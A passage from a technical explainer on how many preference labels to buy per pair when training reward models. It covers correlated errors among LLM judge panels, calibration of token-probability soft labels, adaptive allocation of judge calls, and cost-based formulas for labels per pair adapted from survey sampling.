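Going from 10 judges to 32 more than triples the number of calls but adds only the equivalent of 0.4 of a judge. The formula covers only errors that vary from pair to pair. If every judge overrates the first response by the same amount on all pairs, averaging does not reduce that error.

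Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers answer 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI datasets, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human majority's. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the correlation was 0.44, and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

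On those pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, though a developer needs known answers to identify that judge. Choosing models from different companies helped little. In the main dataset, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the
most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the instruction barely changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason before answering lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94.

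These counts somewhat overstate how much the models share a bias. On a contested item many people also differ from the majority, so even independent human labels have correlated errors by this definition. When Kohli applied the formula to ten simulated human labels per item, they counted as only 4.0 to 5.8. But item difficulty is not the main cause of the correlation between the models' errors. Shuffling those errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06.

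### What 32 judges were worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* uses a measure better suited to soft labels. For each item, it compares the share of judges choosing each answer with the share among 100 people. A random group of people would also miss those shares, with an average squared error inversely proportional to the group's size. The panel's human equivalent is the size of the group with the same average squared error as the panel.

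The researchers used 32 models and 1,000 items from each of the ChaosNLI datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide how two sentences are logically related. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations, which is closer to a preference judgement. The last column is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of similar judges, with the measured averages and correlations held fixed.

| Dataset | Effective judges, from errors against the majority | Human equivalent of 32 judges | Human equivalent of unlimited judges |
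|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 3.99 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 3.45 | 3.66 |

A soft label from 32 AI judges was therefore about as accurate as one from two to four randomly chosen people. On a set of online comments classified as toxic or not, a different panel of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.5 people. A third measure gives higher figures for the ChaosNLI panels, 4.2 to 6.5, but it measures how varied the judges' errors are, and a panel with varied errors can still have an average far from the human average.

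Choosing the panel carefully helped more than enlarging it. The team started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with less accurate models that made different mistakes. This raised the human equivalent by 11% to 33% and slightly improved accuracy. The team picked the replacements and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain on new data is probably smaller.

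### One judge per pair, but not the same judge

The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to the label on a single pair but does not limit a whole dataset in the same way, because errors that all the judges share still cancel in training if they follow no pattern across pairs.

A developer can also use several models without buying repeated labels by randomly assigning each pair to one model. Because the log loss is linear in the label, the expected training target is the same as if every model had labelled every pair. The models' individual biases average out over the dataset, and each call still labels a new pair. Having every model label every pair removes the chance variation in which model labels which pair, just as judging each pair in both orders removes the chance variation in position. But with nine judges, it covers only a ninth as many pairs for the same number of calls.

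Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a variance formula that shows why the number of models matters even in a large dataset. Leaving out the interactions, the variance of an average score over n items, J judges, K wordings and c calls per combination is

V_item/n + V_judge/J + V_wording/K + V_call/(nJKc).

As in the formula for human annotators, adding items does not reduce the judge term. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the judge term made up 44% of the variance, and differences between repeated calls made up less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the single-judge, single-wording setup and reduced the standard error by only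 another 5%.

Averaging AI judgments improved individual preference labels only slightly when judges compared the two responses directly. Messing compared AI labels with human votes on 4,676 pairs from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). For direct comparisons, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human voter from 68.3% to 69.6%. When judges instead rated each response on a five-point scale, averaging raised agreement from 67.0% to 72.5%. The 1.3-point gain for direct comparisons took fourteen extra calls per pair, which could have labelled fourteen more pairs.

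### A soft label from one call

Repeated calls to one judge are often unnecessary. If the judge answers immediately with "A" or "B", the developer can read the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to sum to 1. At temperature 1, the result is q, the value that the average of many calls would approach. This removes the term q(1 − q)/m with one call, or two if the developer wants both response orders.

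Kim and colleagues, who introduced DPO-PRO, list this as one way to get the soft label their loss needs, along with averaging repeated answers and asking the judge for a number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that taking the mean of a judge's answer distribution consistently worked better than taking its most likely answer, whether the judge scored responses one at a time, in pairs or in lists.

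The probabilities can be badly wrong, though. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports results for 490 pairs on which most token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. When the judge gave response A a probability below 0.2, that probability averaged 0.03, but A won 31% of the time. Training on a soft label of 0.03 pushes the margin towards −3.48, while the observed win rate corresponds to a margin of −0.80. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for probabilities that the judge stated in words. But where the stated probabilities averaged 0.69, A won only 46% of the time.

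*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also describes judges as badly overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options when their judgments are read from token probabilities. Repeated calls would not fix either fault, since they estimate the same q.

A judge that writes out its reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the final token, so that token's probability reflects its confidence given one chain of reasoning. Another call might reach the opposite answer through different reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning can collapse the spread of the answer distribution and often makes the judgements worse. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, turning on reasoning raised a Gemma judge's variation between calls from 0.013 to 0.093. For such a judge, repeated calls capture variation that the final token's probability misses. This matters more as reasoning judges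 become more common, a trend that *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) attributes to their higher accuracy and transparency.

Developers can correct overconfidence with a sample of human labels, and one label per pair is enough. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which fits a single number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* uses linear probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge itself, which also made it less sensitive to response order.

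### Giving more calls to uncertain items

Two papers from 2026 study how to divide a budget of judge calls among a fixed list of responses when the judge scores some more consistently than others. In both, the scores are numerical, and the aim is to estimate the judge's mean score for each response.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, minimise the largest error on any item. If the score of item i has variance σᵢ² and the item has received nᵢ judge calls so far, they give the next call to the item with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ. Each item ends up with calls in proportion to its variance, which makes all the standard errors equal. For instance, with a budget of 33 calls and two items whose variances are 0.09 and 0.24, the items get 9 and 24 calls, and both standard errors are 0.10. An even split would give standard errors of 0.07 and 0.12.

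With a total budget of C calls, the largest error is at most about √(Σσᵢ²/C), up to a logarithmic factor. The variances are usually unknown, so the algorithm first calls the judge equally often on every item. It then applies the same rule to a deliberately high estimate of each variance, so that an item whose first few scores happened to agree still gets enough calls.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, using two small models as judges, each scoring four qualities. At the same budget, the adaptive rule had a smaller worst error than an even split in all eight combinations of judge and quality. For helpfulness scores from GPT-4.1 nano, its worst error was 0.265 with 50,000 calls, compared with 0.413 for an even split with 50,000 calls and 0.291 with 100,000. They conclude that the adaptive rule roughly halves the number of calls needed, but 50,000 adaptive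 calls matched or beat 100,000 evenly split calls in only four of the eight combinations, and came fairly close in the others.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, add a choice of judges with different prices. They weight each score by the inverse of its variance and let the developer choose how to combine the errors on different items, from the sum of absolute errors to the largest one. However the errors are combined, the best plan for each item uses only the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. For example, a judge that costs 1 and has a variance of 0.24 is better value than one that costs 5 and has a variance of 0.06, because the products are 0.24 and 0.30.

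The best split of the budget across items does depend on which error is minimised. Minimising the largest error requires spending on each item in proportion to its cost times its variance, which is Saha and colleagues' rule when there is one judge. Minimising the total squared error requires spending in proportion to the square root of that product, so noisy items get a smaller share than under the first rule.

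The advice to use one judge per item assumes that all the judges are unbiased and independent, which is why it differs from the case for panels. If every judge's mean score is correct, the judges differ only in how much a given level of precision costs. When judges have different biases, using only one leaves all of its bias in the score. Experiments on HelpSteer2 suggest that this bias matters. The adaptive method beat an even split across three judges and approached the best possible allocation, but its error levelled off above zero as the budget grew. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because the judges' mean scores differ from the consensus scores used as the target.

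Both methods suit a developer who needs an accurate score for each item on a list, for example to decide which responses to keep. Training on a population of pairs doesn't require any single label to be accurate. The larger budget in Saha and colleagues' experiment averages 100 calls per response. At that rate, 100,000 calls would cover 1,000 preference pairs. With the example's intraclass correlation of 0.125, those calls would estimate the average loss about as precisely as single labels on 7,500 pairs.

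## How many labels per pair should a given budget buy?

For most human preference data, a developer should buy one label per pair, because a human label usually costs far more than generating the two responses. Extra labels on the same pair are worth buying when a new pair costs about as much as a label, or when new prompts run out.

### Adding the cost of a pair

The comparison at a fixed number of labels treated new pairs as free. Suppose instead that a pair costs c_pair before anyone labels it, to find a prompt and generate two responses, and that each label costs c_label. A budget C then buys n = C/(c_pair + m·c_label) pairs with m labels each. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

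Var(L) = (V_pair + V_label/m)(c_pair + m·c_label)/C.

Only two terms of the product depend on m. One, m·V_pair·c_label, grows with m, and the other, V_label·c_pair/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √[(V_label/V_pair)(c_pair/c_label)].

Survey statisticians have used this rule for decades. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, apply it to surveys in which interviewers question several women in each area they visit. An area corresponds to a preference pair, and an interview to a label. They credit the solution to Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977), and Cohen (2001) takes an equivalent formula from a 1953 textbook by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow. In the eight countries that Aliaga and Ren examined, adding an area cost 10 to 52 times as much as an interview, and the best number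 of interviews per area was between 13 and 47.

Since m must be a whole number, it helps to ask when one more label per pair pays for itself. Going from m to m + 1 adds V_pair·c_label to the product and removes V_label·c_pair/[m(m + 1)]. The extra label therefore lowers the variance only if

m(m + 1) < (V_label/V_pair)(c_pair/c_label).

The right-hand side must exceed 2 to justify a second label, 6 to justify a third and 12 to justify a fourth. In the example with clear and contested pairs, V_label/V_pair is 7. The last two columns of the table below compare standard errors with those from buying one label per pair on the same budget.

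| c_pair/c_label | m from the formula | Best whole number | Standard error at the best m | Standard error at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 140% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 91% | 108% |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5 | 73% | 77% |

When a pair costs as much as a label, buying three labels per pair instead of one lowers the standard error by 9% for the same budget, and buying two lowers it by 8%. The variance changes little if the number of labels per pair is moderately above or below the best one. In a survey in Haiti, interviewers questioned 33 women per area when the best number was 13, and Aliaga and Ren calculate that this raised the standard error by 11%.

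### When the trained model is the target

For the gradient, B and W replace V_pair and V_label, which can change the answer greatly. When the example's model is near its optimum, W is roughly 400 times B, so the formula gives about 20 labels per pair if a pair and a label cost the same. If the model is well-specified and exactly at its optimum, B is zero and the formula has no finite answer, which taken literally means spending the whole budget on labels for a single pair.

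That is absurd, since one pair contains almost no information about the others. The large-sample argument ignores coverage, but the linear regression formula includes it. Let r be c_pair/c_label and T₀ the number of labels the budget would buy if pairs were free. With k features, the error on new inputs is σ²k/[m(n − k − 1)], where n = T₀/(r + m). It is smallest at

m = √[rT₀/(k + 1)] − r.

The table gives the best whole number for a budget worth 10,000 labels.

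| c_pair/c_label | Loss, V_label/V_pair = 7 | Regression, 500 features | Regression, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 24 |

The match between the middle columns is a coincidence, because the regression answer also depends on the budget. Since the effective number of features is unknown, the last two columns are better read as a range. At equal costs, three labels per pair is the safer choice, because choosing three instead of 13 raises the error by 17% if the effective number of features is 50, while choosing 13 instead of three more than doubles the error if it is 500.

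When the model is misspecified, the best number of labels per pair moves back towards the best number for the loss. In the model with a single margin shared by every pair, W/B is 7.3, and the best numbers are again one, three and five.

### What pairs and labels cost

Published prices are rough. The blog tianpan.co (2026) puts a crowdworker's label at about $0.08, an expert's at about $1 and an AI label at under $0.003. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, cite an estimate of $0.67 for a human preference judgement and put the cost of scoring a sample with GPT-4o at about $0.005. Their scoring method has GPT-4o write a reference answer, so a fair guess is that generating one response costs $0.005 and generating two costs $0.01.

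| Source of the label | Price | c_pair/c_label if a pair costs $0.01 | Best m if V_label/V_pair = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $1.00 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Human preference judgement | $0.67 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Crowdworker | $0.08 | 0.13 | 1 |
| AI judge | $0.003 | 3.3 | 5 |

For human labels, the conclusion holds even if these prices are far off. When a pair costs one cent and a label costs 67 cents, a second label per pair lowers the variance of the loss only if V_label is more than 134 times V_pair.

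The five labels in the last row are probably too many, because the variance ratio of 7 comes from disagreement between people, and repeated calls to one judge can vary far less.

The formula also leaves out bias, which remains however large m is. Tianpan.co warns that the labels that are cheapest to buy can end up costing the most once a team has to repair the damage. The developer should therefore choose an acceptable source of labels before deciding how many to buy.

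Pairs are expensive when people write the prompts. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters* reports that AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and PhDs $50 to $100 an hour for evaluation work. Suppose an expert paid $60 an hour takes 20 minutes to write a difficult prompt and 10 minutes to compare two answers. Each pair then costs about $20 before labeling, and each label costs $10. With a variance ratio of 7, four labels per pair is best.

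At the other extreme, LM Arena's users type their own prompts and vote without payment, so every new pair comes with one label. Getting a second label for an old pair would take extra work, so one label per pair is the natural design.

### Long transcripts and scarce prompts

Transcripts from agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can take much longer to read than a chat answer. An annotator who reads 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes to read two transcripts of 10,000 words each, so at $60 an hour one label costs $80. If running the agent twice costs $4, c_pair/c_label is 0.05 and one label per pair is best.

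Some agent tasks need a purpose-built environment, such as a software project with tests, but the developer can often reuse it. A $100 environment used for 50 pairs adds only $2 to the cost of each pair, which raises the ratio to 0.075.

An annotator who has compared two transcripts can read a third and then compare all three pairs, so 50% more reading yields three comparisons instead of one. But the comparisons share transcripts, as they did in InstructGPT's rankings, and all reflect the same person's tastes.

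When prompts are scarce, a developer can still spread the labels for each prompt over different pairs of responses. For example, a developer with 2,000 questions about a rare disease and money for 6,000 labels can afford three labels per question. Between-pair variance comes partly from the prompt and partly from the responses sampled for it. Three labels on one pair average out only annotator noise, whereas one label on each of three pairs also averages out the variation between responses. If responses are cheap to generate, new ones are therefore better than repeated labels, unless the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

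The best number of responses to generate depends on the same prices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a common method that samples N responses to a prompt and pairs the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. A larger N makes each comparison more informative by widening the gap between the two responses, but it also concentrates the comparisons on a narrow range of responses, leaving fewer links between mediocre and good ones. They advise a larger N when labels are the bottleneck and a smaller N when generation is.

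Responses cost half a cent each, so human labels are clearly the main expense. But the analysis assumes an error-free way to identify the best response. If a person has to do it, they must read all N responses, so the cost of a label rises with N.

### Measuring the variances in a pilot

When prices don't settle the question, the developer can measure V_pair and V_label on a small random sample. Different people label a few hundred pairs at least twice each, and the developer computes the current model's loss on every label. The between-pair mean square, MS_between, is m times the variance of the pairs' average losses. The within-pair mean square, MS_within, is the variance of the losses on one pair, averaged over pairs. Then

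V_label ≈ MS_within and V_pair ≈ (MS_between − MS_within)/m.

The subtraction is necessary because annotator noise also makes the pair averages differ. Suppose 300 pairs with two labels each give mean squares of 0.27 between pairs and 0.21 within pairs. The estimates are then V_label = 0.21 and V_pair = (0.27 − 0.21)/2 = 0.03, a ratio of 7. If a pair costs as much as a label, the developer should buy three labels per pair.

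These estimates are very uncertain. For the example population of clear and contested pairs, the standard error is 0.033 for V_label and 0.016 for V_pair. The range within two standard errors of the V_pair estimate is from slightly below zero to 0.063. At the upper end, the variance ratio is 3.3 and two labels per pair are best, while at the lower end the formula puts no limit on m.

The usual approximation for normally distributed data would make V_label look about twice as precise, with a standard error of 0.017. Cochran notes that positive kurtosis (relatively common extreme values) makes an estimated variance less reliable than this approximation implies. Preference losses can easily have positive kurtosis. On the example's clear pairs, nine labels in ten give a loss of 0.13 and the tenth gives 2.13, so a few surprising votes determine much of the estimate.

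A pilot of 1,200 pairs would halve the standard errors and narrow the choice to between two and four labels per pair. Putting the pilot's 600 labels on 150 pairs, four to a pair, would reduce the standard error of V_pair from 0.016 to 0.011 without more labels, because four labels on a pair allow six comparisons and two allow only one. So repeated labels are better than new pairs for measuring V_pair, even when they are worse for training.

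A rough estimate of this ratio is often enough. If the true ratio is 7 and costs are equal, choosing two labels per pair instead of three raises the standard error by less than 1%, choosing five raises it by 4%, and choosing nine raises it by 15%.

Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) prove a comparable result in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They study how to evaluate a decision rule by spending a budget on judgments from experts or language models about what would have happened under different decisions. The planner estimates each source's bias and noise from a pilot. If the planner can find the best allocation, the extra error from relying on those estimates has an upper bound that shrinks to zero as the estimates improve.

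The pilot must use the model the developer cares about, because its margins affect both variances. Estimates from the start of training, when margins are small, may be wrong by the end.

### Should every pair get the same number of labels?

Cochran gives a rule for dividing a sample between groups that differ in variability and cost. If group h makes up a share W_h of the population, has standard deviation S_h and costs c_h per observation, its sample size should be proportional to W_hS_h/√c_h. The groups' true shares must be known, and the average must weight each group by its share.

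In the example, this rule leads to opposite allocations for the loss and the gradient. The standard deviation of a label's loss is 0.60 on clear pairs and 0.24 on contested ones, so 71% of the labels should go to clear pairs. For a gradient with equally sensitive margins, the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.49, so 62% should go to contested pairs. A developer who allocates labels to get a precise loss would give too few to the pairs with the noisiest gradients. Within each group, each label should still go to a different pair unless new pairs are expensive.

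A developer can also buy two labels per pair first, then a third only if those two disagree. This always produces the same majority as buying three, because a third label can't outvote two that match. At InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, the developer buys an average of 2.27 labels per pair instead of 3.

A tie is also a sign that a pair is contested. In the example, contested pairs make up half of all pairs but 73% of the ties. If all margins are equally sensitive, a third label on a tied pair contains about 20% more information on average than a label on a random new pair. That advantage can disappear if the new pair covers something the dataset lacks.

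### Relabelling suspect pairs

Chen and colleagues' experiments and *ActiveLab* both favoured checking suspicious labels over repeating every label. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) studies the same idea when a neural network is used to choose which examples to label. Forhad and Shi spend 20% of a fixed total budget on relabelling. They use a second classifier, trained on the network's internal features, to help find labels that are likely to be wrong.

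Relabelling random examples made very little difference when the network's training examples had been chosen at random. It visibly helped when the network had picked the examples itself, and relabelling suspicious ones helped more. Forhad and Shi explain that a network picks the examples with the most influence on its decisions, so a labelling mistake on one of them does more harm. With moderate label noise, letting the network pick was worse than choosing examples at random.

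Their theoretical argument for relabelling is less convincing. It uses a Poisson distribution, which gives a 0.7% chance of three errors on one example when the annotator is wrong 40% of the time. But three independent labels with that error rate are all wrong 6.4% of the time. The argument also treats asking one expert repeatedly as equivalent to asking several. This equivalence fails if the expert has a lasting preference or remembers the first answer, so sending a suspect preference pair to someone else is safer.

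How the developer uses the original label matters just as much. The table shows the preference rate and margin that a well-specified model would learn for the necklace pair, where p* is 0.75, under different ways of using extra labels. The last row assumes that the model already favours the more popular response.

| Procedure | Learned preference rate | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Count every label once | 0.75 | 1.10 |
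| Third label after a tie, one soft label per pair | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Third label after a tie, majority label | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| Discard pairs whose two labels disagree | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Replace a label that contradicts the model with a new one | 0.94 | 2.71 |

The last procedure can change a minority vote to a majority vote but never the reverse. Keeping both labels and counting each once removes this bias. Earlier labels decide whether the developer buys another, but the new label still favours the first response with probability p*. Contested pairs still gain weight, which matters if the model is misspecified.

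Replacing labels, like taking a majority vote, introduces a bias that matters for questions of taste but may be desirable when the original label was a mistake.

### Choosing pairs with small margins

A developer can look for new contested pairs before paying for any labels, instead of relabelling existing ones. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses to each prompt from a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B, which gives 28 possible pairs. They compared labelling only the pair with the smallest margin, only the pair with the largest margin, or only a random pair. Training on the smallest margins consistently gave the best model, and training on the largest gave the worst. When they ranked pairs across the whole dataset, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 significantly lowered the model's win rate.

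This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who got better reward models by discarding pairs with similar scores. The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used a reward model as the annotator, which labels a pair the same way every time, even when the two responses are nearly equal, whereas people's labels on such pairs would be close to random.

A small margin also does not show whether both responses are good or both are bad. In *Alignment Data Map*, Lee and colleagues took the UltraFeedback prompts whose responses had similar scores and split them by average quality. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each part with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Training on the high-quality part, a third of the dataset, gave a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 5.2% for the low-quality part and 17.5% for the full dataset. With DPO, the high-quality part did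 about as well as the full dataset. On a smaller dataset with human labels, SimPO's win rates ranged only from 4.2% to 4.8% across all the training sets, so the benefit of selection is less certain.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* added new pairs similar to those on which the reward model was wrong or less confident, rather than repeating labels on the same pairs. For each human-labelled pair that the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs and had AI judges label them. If the model chose correctly and gave that answer probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.75 led to two more pairs.

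Selecting pairs by margin changes the mix of pairs but not any pair's preference rate, so a well-specified model still converges to the right margins, but a misspecified one may not. Suppose the example's model has one margin for all pairs and the developer selects contested pairs three times as often as clear ones. The average preference rate in the dataset falls from 0.75 to 0.675, and the fitted margin falls from 1.10 to 0.73. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its selection probability restores the original average but loses some precision.

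However, weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of being selected. A developer who labels only small-margin pairs will miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. Reserving some of the budget for randomly chosen pairs keeps those cases in the data, and the random pairs can also serve as the next pilot sample.
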